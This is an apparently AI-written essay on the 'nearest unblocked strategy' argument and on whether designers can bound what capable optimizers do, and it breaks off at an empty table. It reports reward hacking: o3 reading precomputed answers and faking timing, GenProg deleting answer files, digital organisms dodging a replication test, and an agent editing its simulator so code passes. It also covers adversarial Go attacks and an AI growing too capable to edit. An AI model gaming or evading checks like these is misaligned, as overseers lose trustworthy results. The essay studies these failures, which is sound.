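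| Run advertisements that persuade people to take heroin | Penalize AIs that persuade people to use drugs |

After the last patch, the AI goes back to taking out the garbage, and everything seems fine. It then becomes so capable that nobody can edit it against its will, and it discovers that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme amounts of opiates, then look after their twitching bodies.

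The story gives the programmers favorable conditions, since they see each plan before the AI carries it out and can edit its objective until the end. Yudkowsky concedes that it might end less badly if the AI kept checking new kinds of plans with its users, but he would not want to depend on this.

In each round, the AI's best option is X, and the programmers add a penalty that covers X. The new best option is X′, the "nearest unblocked strategy", which resembles X but falls just outside the penalty. The resemblance comes from the unchanged objective and doesn't require malice. Heroin scored well because it produces intense happiness, and the objective still rewards intense happiness, so the AI's next choice is likely to be something else that produces it.

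Yudkowsky gives three preconditions for the problem, which correspond closely to the first three premises:

- The system selects by consequences, or runs some other search in which a similar option can meet the same standard.
- The domain is rich, so people can't be certain that they have correctly described all the options near X.
- People can't state exactly what they value in that domain.

Tic-tac-toe fails the second precondition. If a program's objective penalizes playing in the center, one patch is enough, because the board has only eight other squares and anyone can check that none of them works almost like the center while escaping the definition of "center". Chess is far too large for a person to search, but it fails the third precondition, because a program can recognize a win exactly and nobody has to keep correcting the definition of a win. Arbital gives one exception for chess.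 If an early chess program kept throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board for some strange reason, a rule against that might make it throw the queen onto the left edge.

Both exceptions apply to the abstract games. Someone who wants to win an actual chess match can also bribe the referee, drug the opponent or secretly switch pieces, and a list of such tricks has no obvious end.

Yudkowsky also sees the pattern in human behavior. When a government outlaws a profitable practice, businesses often move to the closest practice that is still legal. He admits that people who obey the law are a poor analogy for an algorithm. The example shows that the pattern occurs where a system has similar incentives and many options, but it doesn't show how often an AI would follow it.

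### Patches without a fixed set

The programmers' rounds follow the same loop as the beam algorithm, but the programmers have no fixed set and no way to search one for the worst case.

In the drug story, the AI's options grow. Heroin wasn't one at first, and altering brains became one only after the last patch. A round without problems therefore shows only that the current system, at its current level of ability, selected nothing bad. Yudkowsky makes the general point in *AGI Ruin* that a dangerous problem may not appear at safer levels of ability, or "may recur after being suppressed by a first patch".

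No one in the story searches for the worst case either. The programmers wait until a bad plan turns up, and that plan is the one that scores highest on human happiness, which may not be the most harmful one the prohibitions miss. They could ask a second AI to look for gaps in the prohibitions, but they would have to know that it was at least as good at finding them as the first AI will become.

They could also read each plan and reject the bad ones, which is the subject of premise 4. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that people can't think of every option a smarter system considers, and often can't judge even the ones they see. For example, if people in the thirteenth century were given a correct design for an air conditioner, they couldn't tell why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws they didn't know. He suspects that a superintelligence might be unable to beat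 a person at abstract tic-tac-toe, but would defeat people by "magic" of this kind in a domain as poorly understood as the human mind.

An obvious reply is that checking is often easier than finding. Most people can't find the factors of a large number, but anyone with a calculator can check them. Yudkowsky claims that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's plan before it acts, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. This seems too strong, because a good explanation can make a plan easy to check even if it was very hard to invent. But the person checking needs to know that the explanation is honest and leaves nothing out. That is much harder than multiplying two numbers when the plan's effects depend on how markets, cells or other people behave.

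### A thousand near-equivalents

Even a good prohibition might fail if it has to cover many options. Suppose that 1,000 options would each serve the AI about as well as heroin, and that a prohibition covers each one with probability 0.99, independently of the others. The probability that it covers all of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004. On average it misses ten, and any one of those would be enough to defeat it. An even chance of covering all 1,000 would require a probability of 0.9993 for each.

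But the options in the drug story are not independent. A prohibition on "forcing any psychoactive drug on people" covers heroin, cocaine and thousands of other substances, including some that nobody has invented. It works for all of them if the AI has learned that concept correctly, and may fail for all of them if it hasn't. Suppose the 1,000 options fall into equal groups, each covered or missed as a whole, and each group still has a 0.99 probability of being covered.

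| Number of groups | Options in each group | Probability of covering all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.00004 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.99 |

The probability for any single option is the same in every row, so the result depends only on how many separate ideas the designers have to get right. In the drug story, they need several. Each patch after the first covers a fairly broad category, but the next plan uses something outside the category the programmers had in mind, such as machines, then paid helpers, then advertising.

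A single broader concept could in principle cover everything. Yudkowsky grants on the Arbital page that if an AI fully grasped human values, the instruction "do X, but not low-value X" would be enough. He doubts that people can convey such a concept with examples. "Poisonous" is one word, but the set of poisonous molecules has a very complicated shape. Similarly, he thinks a few plans labeled "not what we meant" would be unlikely to teach an AI everything people mean by "low-value". This argument depends on the limits of teaching by example, so better teaching methods could weaken it.

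Dependence can also weaken a defense, which is why the seven hidden keys in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* add so little protection. If seven barriers each failed 1 percent of the time independently, all of them would fail together once in 10¹⁴ attempts. With one common cause, they could all fail together 1 percent of the time. Assuming independence therefore makes a stack of barriers look stronger than it is, even though it makes a long list of prohibitions look weaker.

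In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) studied how much information a designer must put into an objective to make it safe. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores only outcomes and ignores the actions that produced them. In one of their examples, an agent maintains the software of an energy grid and scores well when there are few outages and the code passes its simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the code still passes. They agree that a designer can usually patch any particular failure after identifying it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

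Their first theorem puts the minimum amount of information at

(1/p) × D(v ‖ q)

where v is the lowest acceptable performance on a scale from 0 to 1, and q is roughly how well things go when a capable agent maximizes an arbitrary objective. D(v ‖ q) is the KL divergence between two biased coins that come up heads with probabilities v and q. For any particular outcome, one can ask how likely a capable agent is to be able to bring it about, on average over the environments it might find itself in; p is the highest such probability for any outcome. If p is small, a designer who describes one good outcome has achieved little, since it will probably turn out to be unattainable. The objective has to identify many alternatives.

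The theorem assumes that the value of each outcome is independent of the others, so an agent that learns one outcome is terrible learns nothing about the rest. The first row of the table relies on this assumption, which Marklund and colleagues recognize as a limitation. Their second theorem relaxes it by grouping outcomes into cells whose members are all equally good, so that one judgment covers a whole cell. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the probability of being able to reach the most attainable cell. They argue that grouping helps little, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. If either every outcome in a cell is attainable or none is, the cell is no easier to reach than any single member.

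That last step excludes the designer's best case by assumption. A broad concept such as "the cauldron is full and nobody is hurt" covers very many outcomes. Even if any particular outcome is rarely attainable, at least some of them are in almost any environment, so p could be close to 1 for a cell like this.

The minimum length of a safe objective depends heavily on p. If v = 0.5 and q = 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. The minimum is then 2.3 billion bits, or about 290 megabytes, if p is one in a billion, but only about 290 bytes, roughly a short paragraph, if p is one in a thousand. Marklund and colleagues give figures of millions or billions of terabytes because they suppose that specifying even one safe outcome might take terabytes. The real requirement could be higher than any of these lower limits, but the theorem alone doesn't show that a safe objective is too long to write.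 That depends on how broadly the agent generalizes and how rare good outcomes are, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

### Would anyone build such a system?

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop training AI on human preferences, commented under the original Arbital page. He found the reasoning basically sensible but took it as an argument against one approach, in which an AI pursues an explicitly defined goal. He thought any design with this problem would probably be unworkable for many other reasons, so he was inclined not to expect it to be a problem. A system that maximizes X, with a makeshift penalty for bad ways of getting X, looked "totally doomed" to him, and he thought it unlikely that anyone would build one. In his view, if people can't define what they want, they need a system that doesn't maximize an explicit definition.

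Christiano wasn't sure that he and Yudkowsky disagreed about anything except other people. He expected reasonable researchers to spend most of their time on designs that work, or that fail for subtle reasons. He also thought that when AI researchers dismiss the problem, they may simply mean that advanced systems won't pursue explicitly represented goals.

Yudkowsky replied that he had trouble finding the exact point of disagreement, and proposed that it was whether the advanced systems that matter will select by consequences, or "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He thought they would. He guessed that Christiano would say no and point to "approval agents", Christiano's idea for AIs that choose whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that these would also turn out to maximize something once somebody worked out the design further. He promised to clarify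 on the page that the problem arises from selecting by consequences, or from limited maximizing, in a rich domain where nobody can write down the relevant values precisely.

The two agree that the conclusion follows for a certain kind of system, but they disagree about premise 1. Christiano's forecast of what people would build looks half right. According to Marklund and colleagues, a coding agent's reward can combine the number of tests passed, a model of human ratings and a written set of principles, which sounds much like the makeshift objective he thought nobody would use. But developers often stop training early and deploy the system with its parameters frozen, so it is not explicitly maximizing that reward. Marklund and colleagues leave open when frozen systems are safe. Whether training still produces systems that select by consequences is an empirical question, and the drug story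 is not evidence either way.

### Searches that should not run

In *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, Yudkowsky writes that an AGI should never run "a search that will hurt you if the search comes up non-empty". The happiness AI runs such a search. It looks for anything that makes people happier and isn't on the list of prohibitions, and the programmers are safe only as long as it finds nothing terrible. Each patch is an attempt to make the search come up empty. Yudkowsky would have them redesign the AI so that it never runs the search, and use the computing power for something else. He reasons that if an AI would harm people as soon as it could, its designers have already built something that is in some sense trying to harm them, and they are relying on its weakness.

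He recommends whitelisting instead of blacklisting, because a blacklist allows any option people failed to think of, while a whitelist prohibits everything they haven't approved. If the AI discovers a powerful new method in a millisecond, it has to wait for an operator to approve it, so nobody has to notice the discovery in time to prohibit it. The uncertainty set then only has to contain the approved strategies, which people can write down, rather than every strategy the AI might find.

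Approved actions can still cause problems when repeated. A whitelist that contains only "carry a bucket of water to the cauldron" permits 4,000 trips. Designers also have to know which searches the system runs, which is easy for AlphaZero's hand-built search over moves but much harder for a search that training may have produced inside a network.

The most serious difficulty comes from Yudkowsky's own premise 4. In *AGI Ruin*, he argues that an AI powerful enough to stop others from building dangerous AI would have to use facts about the world that people don't know, in plans they couldn't have made themselves. A list of plans that people already understand would exclude these plans too. If operators instead approve new plans as they arise, they have to judge plans whose consequences, on his account, they often can't foresee.

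## What exactly cannot be specified?

"Nobody can write down what a capable optimizer might do" could mean that the strategy space is infinite, that nobody can list the system's possible outputs, that nobody can list the kinds of event those outputs might cause, or that no procedure can decide whether a program is safe. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on all of these claims, and some of them are false.

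### A finite universe

No physical machine can choose among infinitely many strategies, because it has a finite memory and a finite time to work in. Seth Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated how much computing all the matter within our cosmic horizon could have done since the big bang. A system's energy limits its speed. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E at most 2E/πħ elementary operations a second, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. The energy of all that matter is roughly ρc² × c³t³, where ρ is its density, c is the speed of light and t is the age of the universe. Multiplying by t, dividing by ħ and ignoring small factors gives

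operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10¹²⁰

A similar calculation from entropy limits the memory to about 10⁹⁰ bits, or 10¹²⁰ if gravity can store information too. By comparison, Lloyd estimated that all the computers built by about 2001 had performed no more than 2 × 10³¹ operations, a deliberate overestimate.

So no optimizer has ever examined more than about 10¹²⁰ strategies one at a time. This is a real bound, and nobody had to list any strategies to find it. But it excludes none of the outcomes people worry about, because it covers everything matter has ever done, including every war and epidemic. It does rule out trying every input to the kilobyte program, but a guided search doesn't need to try them all.

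Physics can also give much tighter limits. Since nothing travels faster than light, an AI switched on a minute ago can't yet have affected anything on Mars. This limit is exact and holds even for strategies nobody has thought of, but it does little to protect people on Earth.

### Every possible reply

Suppose a language model can act only by writing replies of up to 1,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, from a vocabulary of 100,000. The number of replies with exactly 1,000 tokens is

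100,000¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰

and the shorter ones add only about one part in 100,000. Nobody could print them all, but a programmer can define the set in one line and check in a moment whether a given text belongs to it. The set is therefore stated as exactly as the beam's range of weights.

The length limit excludes a few outputs. A reply carries at most 1,000 × log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16,600 bits, or about 2 kilobytes, so no single reply can contain an arbitrary one-megabyte program, though it can include a link to download one.

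The designers can't define the set of effects that the model's replies have on readers and machines. If e(s, w) is the effect of sending text s into a world in state w, the designers know every possible s but only part of w, and they have no formula for e. For example, a command that deletes a folder does nothing on a printed page, but it deletes the folder if a coding agent runs it. Even if the model could only answer "yes" or "no", a "yes" could kill a patient if a nurse had asked whether a dose was safe.

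The rules of chess specify exactly what each of AlphaZero's moves does to the board. The effects of a language model's outputs, however, depend on people and machines that its designers may never have encountered.

### Small worlds

Decision theorists have a similar problem. In the 1950s the statistician Leonard Savage built a theory of rational choice from acts, states of the world and consequences. In his example, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has to decide what to do with a sixth, which may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With three acts and two states, there are only six consequences. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg would spoil the whole omelet, Savage replaces the two states with four.

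That remedy works because the cook can ask the question. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage thought it would be "utterly ridiculous" to apply his decision theory outside a small world, one in which a person can examine in advance the implications of anything they might learn. Science is not a small world. Binmore remarks that nobody thinks Isaac Newton should have considered the possibility that speeds close to that of light don't add up in the usual way. A game, by contrast, is a small world almost by definition, which fits Yudkowsky's contrast between abstract chess and a chess match with a referee who might take a bribe.

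### Water under the beds

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) describes what happens when a person discovers a possibility they hadn't known about. It builds the states from the acts and consequences the person knows about, and each state assigns one consequence to every act. Suppose a doctor can prescribe drug A or drug B, and a patient either recovers or stays ill. There are 2² = 4 states: both drugs work, only A works, only B works, or neither does. If the doctor learns that a patient can also recover but go deaf, there are 3² = 9 states. If the doctor instead learns of a third drug, there are 2³ = 8.

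They distinguish three kinds of discovery:

- A new consequence. Columbus could have considered that he might sink, turn back or reach India, but he couldn't have included an unknown continent.
- A new act. In 1942 Enrico Fermi produced the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, which led to new ways of making electricity and explosions. People were already familiar with both.
- A new link between an act and a consequence. French doctors in Panama stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred the mosquitoes that carry yellow fever, but the doctors didn't know that mosquitoes spread the disease.

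A rule about consequences can still cover acts that nobody foresaw when it was written. A rule from 1900 against blowing up cities would have covered the atomic bomb, although nobody then could have described one. This supports optimism about bounding an optimizer in advance, because designers who can state a limit on effects don't have to foresee every strategy.

The yellow fever case is harder for the optimist. The doctors knew about the bowls of water and the disease, so complete lists of acts and consequences would have contained both. But they couldn't have learned from those lists that the bowls led to the disease, so they would still have been wrong about e in the notation above.

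Karni and Vierø also propose that old possibilities keep their relative odds when a person revises their beliefs after a discovery. If a person gave two states probabilities of 60 and 40 percent, and then decides that newly discovered states deserve 10 percent, the old ones fall to 54 and 36 percent. This rule doesn't determine how much probability the new states should get, and a person can apply it only after the discovery, whereas a guarantee has to hold beforehand.

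People can also expect to be surprised. Karni and Vierø (2016) model decision-makers who have beliefs about how likely they are to discover unknown consequences and assign a utility to consequences they can't yet describe. Such beliefs could justify proceeding slowly or keeping money in reserve, but an engineer can't test a design against an event that has no description.

The claim that nobody can list every kind of event is literally false, because anyone can complete a list by adding "anything else". But if designers prohibited everything under that heading, a robot couldn't move, because every act has effects that nobody listed. Carrying a bucket across a room, for example, also warms the air slightly and wears down the floor. To prohibit only the important effects, the designers have to say which ones are important.

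### Contracts with gaps

People who write contracts face much the same problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI's reward function with a contract between an employer and a worker. Ideally, the contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every circumstance. Economists and legal scholars have long recognized that writing such a contract is usually impossible. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

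Their list includes reasons for gaps other than a failure of imagination. The parties to a contract may not think of a circumstance, or may decide that a clause isn't worth the cost of drafting. They may also know about the circumstance but leave it out because a court couldn't verify whether it had happened, or because they plan to renegotiate once they know more. Most of these reasons have a counterpart in AI. For example, designers may know exactly what they want but have no technique for training a system to do it.

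Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot learns to move boxes across an empty room, but when it starts work there is a vase in its path. The robot is rewarded only for moving boxes, so it knocks the vase over. A human worker paid only for moving boxes would walk around it. Her contract has no written term about vases either, but courts and custom supply implied terms. If she breaks the vase, she may feel ashamed, lose her job or have to pay for it.

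The designer of a box-carrying robot could add a rule against breaking vases, but the boxes might contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need. Or the vase might be sacred to those people, who believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. "Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment" argues that writing a community's norms into the AI would be as impossible as writing a complete contract. It suggests that researchers instead try to build AI that can consult outside norms as a person does, and it conjectures that any robust solution to alignment will need this.

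Economies run on incomplete contracts, so people can often get good results from an agent without listing everything it might do wrong. But a contract's implied terms work because the worker cares about her money, her reputation or the vase, and because someone is likely to notice if she breaks it. Many of the penalties come only after the damage. An employer who relies on them is trusting the worker and the courts. That may be entirely reasonable, but it doesn't give the employer a limit known in advance. That trust is least reliable if the agent can hide what it did, or if the damage is too large to repair.

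### What the halting problem rules out

The remaining claim is that safety is undecidable, which means no procedure can always give the right yes-or-no answer. The best-known undecidable question is whether a given program will eventually halt or run forever. Suppose a checker always answered this correctly. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of whatever the checker predicts. The checker would be wrong about that program, so no such checker can exist.

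Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, extend this proof to harm. They imagine a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I, and works as follows:

1. Run T on I.
2. When T finishes, harm people.

HaltHarm is a program that harms people if and only if another program, T, halts. A checker that could always tell whether a program will do harm could therefore tell whether any given T halts, which is impossible. "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" then assumes that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program, that the state of the world can supply any input, and that the machine has at least one operation that harms people, and concludes that nobody can compute whether to let it act.

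The proof about HaltHarm is valid, but it rules out much less than the paper's title suggests. It shows that no checker is right about every program and input, but it doesn't rule out being right about a particular one. A related undecidable problem, also mentioned in the paper, is whether a program is a "busy beaver", one that writes the most symbols on a blank tape among all halting programs of its size. Mathematicians had nonetheless found the exact answer for machines with up to four working states, and an online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024.

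Being able to simulate any program isn't enough to make harm undecidable. The proof assumes that running T is harmless because T is isolated from the outside world. If the whole machine were isolated in the same way, we could easily conclude that it never harms anyone. The difficulty comes from the design choice to connect the result of an arbitrary calculation to a harmful act.

Their definition of containment is also strict, because it requires the control to stop the machine whenever there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. Engineers can drop the second requirement and block every program they can't prove safe. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Whether enough useful programs would pass is a practical question.

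Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification, the use of mathematics to prove that a program behaves correctly, works for highly restricted programs such as those that schedule trains. But they argue that a superintelligence couldn't be so restricted and still help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, because it would need a general programming language and the state of the world as its input. The need for a general language is a limited obstacle, since an operator can stop a program written in one after a fixed time. The need for the state of the world as input is a better argument, but that difficulty doesn't depend on whether programs halt.

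*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the theorem but draws a more hopeful conclusion. It argues that although nobody can build a test that works on an arbitrary AI, designers can start with components they have proved safe and combine them only in ways that preserve safety.

They also describe a decidable case. An ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation and always stops. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so in principle someone could check the output for each. A language model might never produce the marker that ends its reply, so developers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly might still run forever, so it needs its own limit.

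Real computers also have finite memory. A machine with M bits has at most 2ᴹ internal states, so if it receives no new input and runs for more than 2ᴹ steps, it must have repeated a state and will loop forever. Someone could therefore compute whether it halts. Melo and colleagues reply that the computer doing the checking would have to be much larger, and checking that computer would take an even larger one.

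One suggestion is that designers aim for about 2⁸⁰ possibilities instead of the 2¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ states of a machine with one megabit of memory. At 10¹⁸ checks a second, checking 2⁸⁰ possibilities would take about two weeks. The larger number is about 10³⁰¹'⁰³⁰, far more than the 10¹²⁰ operations that Lloyd estimates are available in the universe. Both problems are decidable, so they differ only in how much computation they require.

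The checking method also needs something to check each output against. Melo and colleagues assume a "judge", a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. Designers can then run the judge on each output as it appears and replace any it rejects with a harmless answer, instead of testing every input in advance. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge.

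HaltHarm avoids this difficulty because its second step harms people by definition. A real system produces text or signals, and somebody has to work out what effects those will have. Even with a magical device that solved the halting problem, the designers could learn only which text the system would produce, not what a reader would do with it.

### What the designers would have to show

The argument needs a claim about effects, and about what particular people know. Let S be the set of outputs a system could select, K what its designers know, and B a set of effects. An informative bound would satisfy two conditions:

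- For every s in S and every state of the world w compatible with K, e(s, w) is in B.
- B contains none of the outcomes the designers want to avoid.

The pessimist claims that the designers of a capable, misaligned optimizer in a rich domain can't find a bound B that they can show both contains everything the optimizer might do and rules out harm. "Anything physics permits" contains everything the optimizer might do, but it allows harm. "Nobody gets hurt" rules out harm, but the designers can't show that the optimizer will stay within it.

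Yudkowsky's password example meets both. An attacker can try any string, but the only effect that matters is whether the system logs the attacker in, and the system's own code determines that. The designers therefore know e exactly for this purpose. They no longer do once the effect depends on how a person reacts, or on software they have never seen.

The pessimist's claim could also stop being true, because K can grow. Once people understood how yellow fever spreads, the Americans eradicated it in Panama. The bowls of water had been dangerous all along, but nobody could have written a sound rule about them before that discovery. A bound on an AI's effects that nobody can state today might be easy to state later.

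It also matters whether K is true. Before the discovery, a careful doctor might have "proved" that water under a bed cannot spread fever. The doctors only wanted to keep ants out, so nothing was selecting for the disease. But an optimizer that discovers a link its designers have missed may choose actions that exploit it, and may do so repeatedly, if the result raises its score. So the gap between what the system can discover and what its designers know matters more than the size of S.

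The optimist could answer this without understanding the whole world, by knowing one system's possible effects well enough that any remaining surprises are tolerable.

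## Have optimizers left the space their designers assumed?

Search algorithms far weaker than any modern AI have found solutions that relied on effects their designers had not accounted for. In the best-documented case, the algorithm selected only from the options it had been given, but some of those options had effects that the standard model of the hardware leaves out.

### A chip without a clock

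*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) used an evolutionary algorithm to design a circuit on a real chip. The chip was a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer could set. Thompson used a 10 × 10 corner of the grid, and 1,800 bits specified its settings, so the search had exactly 2¹⁸⁰⁰ options, or about 10⁵⁴².

The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock or external timing components, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while the tones vary about 100,000 times more slowly. Many people thought the task was impossible.

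The algorithm started with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each one onto the chip, played ten half-second bursts of tone, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. It then kept the best string and bred 49 others from the population, favoring high scorers and adding random changes. By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did the task without visible error. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks and tested at most 250,000 circuits.

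That is a tiny fraction of 10⁵⁴², so the score must have guided the search well. In earlier experiments, Thompson had scored only whether the output was above or below the threshold between a logical 0 and 1, and those searches failed. As with the kilobyte program, the search needed feedback on partial progress.

Thompson then held the outputs of various cells constant to see which cells mattered. Only 32 of the 100 did. Some of these had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit performed worse when he held their outputs constant. He suggested that they influenced their neighbors through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling, but he didn't establish which.

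The broken assumption was that a cell outputs a 0 or a 1 and affects only the cells wired to it. This holds for ordinary chips because engineers avoid arrangements that would violate it, but Thompson did not restrict his algorithm this way. He knew exactly which outputs the algorithm could produce, but the usual formula for their effects was wrong.

Thompson can't have been very surprised, since he had deliberately removed the usual constraints to let the search use physical behavior that designers normally suppress. He foresaw the kind of solution, though nobody could have drawn this particular circuit in advance. The circuit was fragile. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10°C in which it had evolved, but made some errors when Thompson heated it with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved it to another part of the same chip, its score fell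 by about 7 percent, and the algorithm needed another 100 generations to restore perfect performance.

### An accidental radio

Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* describes an unplanned result from Layzell's attempt to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady alternating signal. The algorithm could connect ten transistors through a board of programmable switches, but it had no capacitors, which normally set the frequency. Stable oscillation was very unlikely to arise by chance, so to get the search started Layzell also rewarded a strong output, even if it was only noise.

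Ten of the 20 runs produced an oscillator within 1 percent of the target frequency. But some circuits scored well without oscillating stably. They seem to have amplified radio signals from PCs elsewhere in the laboratory, using the metal tracks on the circuit board as an aerial. The signals were steady enough over the two-millisecond measurement to score well.

The score relied on the assumption that any steady signal at the output came from the circuit itself. Layzell had guarded against one exception, the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity, by giving no credit for frequencies of 60 Hz or below. Radio signals were above that cutoff. Using them looks like a nearest unblocked strategy, and an engineer who knew that the mains could leak into the measurement might well have thought of radio too.

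It would have been harder to list everything else in the room that could affect a circuit. Some oscillators stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. In earlier experiments, circuits worked only while the oscilloscope that measured them stayed connected, because it gave them a path to ground.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio. A programmer has to decide in advance which parts of the surroundings can influence a simulated circuit, so "the experimenter sets a bound on the possible interactions". For example, if the simulated laboratory contains no PCs, no circuit in it can pick up their signals. Bird and Layzell consider this bound a drawback because they wanted to evolve new kinds of sensor, but a safety engineer might want it.

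### Loopholes in software

A simulation bounds an optimizer's search space only if it works as its programmer believes. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) collected cases in which the simulation didn't work that way, along with many in which the software worked but the score rewarded the wrong thing.

One such project used an evolutionary algorithm called GenProg to repair faulty programs. Programs scored higher the closer their output was to a correct answer stored in a text file. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores but were still broken. One of them had deleted the answer files, and the scoring code gave full marks when it had nothing to compare. In another project, GenProg was supposed to repair a sorting program but made it always return an empty list, which counts as sorted.

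Anyone who asked how the tests could be fooled, as Schneier's security people do by habit, might have foreseen both tricks. But the testers wrote the tests expecting human programmers, who don't usually delete the answers.

Charles Ofria, who studies digital organisms, had to change his safeguard against organisms evolving to replicate faster twice. Whenever a mutation occurred, he measured the mutant in an isolated test environment and eliminated it if it replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant for a while and then rose. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them.

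Ofria gave the test environment the same random inputs as the normal one. Organisms then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their replication, so some of them passed the test by luck. Finally, he tracked replication rates along each family line and eliminated any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors. This worked, probably because he was now measuring replication rates in the normal environment, where he wanted to keep them from rising.

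Lehman and colleagues report that fixes eventually worked in the GenProg projects too. But in another case, an algorithm searching for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms put all the atoms at the same point. The physicists corrected their model, the algorithm found a result that violated a different physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration. The successful fixes are good evidence that patching can work when each failure is visible and wastes only an experiment. In the drug story, the system was more capable and nobody could undo the final failure.

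### Go programs that lose to weak players

All of these experiments left some part of the rules open to exploitation. The board game Go is a harder test of the pessimist's argument, because its rules specify every legal move and its exact effect on the board.

KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any person. In 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* described an AI trained specifically to beat KataGo, which it usually did. The attacker lured KataGo into encircling a group of the attacker's stones, and KataGo then failed to protect the encircling stones from capture. The attacker was otherwise so weak that amateurs could beat it, and people can easily learn to defend against this "cyclic attack".

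*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) examined three defenses. KataGo's developer had already added cyclic positions, mostly constructed by hand, to its training. The researchers put another version through nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original kind was causing the weakness. They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The table shows some of the results, with the defender's search measured in "visits", roughly the number of continuations it examines before each move.

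| Defense | Attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from a separate attacker | 512 | 81% |
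| Nine rounds of training | Cyclic, from the same separate attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is already superhuman at 64 visits, so the defenders in the first six rows were superhuman. The attackers often took little computing power to train. The one that won 91 percent of its games used about 6 percent as much as the program it beat.

The cyclic attack was known, and the defenders had trained on many examples of it. Their designers wrongly assumed they would learn the general idea. The defenders learned to handle the shapes they had seen but lost to variations that a person would find no harder. The gift attack, which was new, leads KataGo to give away two stones needlessly. KataGo then can't recapture in time because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. It makes this mistake even though its network receives a signal marking the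 moves that this rule forbids.

A complete list of legal moves therefore didn't give the defenders' designers an informative bound on who would win. They knew what each move did to the board but not how their own program would reply in every position. Designers can be surprised even when they have no uncertainty about the outside world, because they may not understand the network they trained.

The defenses did help. After the nine rounds, the defender lost only a low single-digit percentage of its games against the attackers it had trained against, and more search almost neutralized one of the new attackers. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program fully robust. Their procedure used 18 times as much computing power to find attacks as to defend against them. *Adversarial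 Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) had suggested that with much more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo might take too much computing power to be practical. That may still be true, but the May 2024 version had more than twice as much of this training as the version tested in that paper and still lost most of its games to a new attacker.

The attackers had the advantage of practicing against a frozen copy of the defender, and they were optimized directly to defeat it. The results are therefore most relevant to safeguards that must withstand an optimizer's attempts to get past them. They don't indicate how often a misaligned system would make such attempts.

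### Cheating on programming tasks

Language models have found loopholes like GenProg's. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, gives models programming and research tasks and scores the results automatically. It designed the tasks to resist cheating and tested them on people and AI agents. Even so, METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes many cases of reward hacking, or scoring well in ways the task's designers did not intend. Most of the examples come from o3, an OpenAI model.

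In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a standard calculation. The scoring code had already computed the correct answer, and o3's program found that answer and returned it. The program also interfered with the timing, so it appeared to take almost no time. The table shows how often METR found reward hacking in two collections of tasks, RE-Bench and HCAST.

| Task | Runs with reward hacking | Rate |
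|---|---|---|
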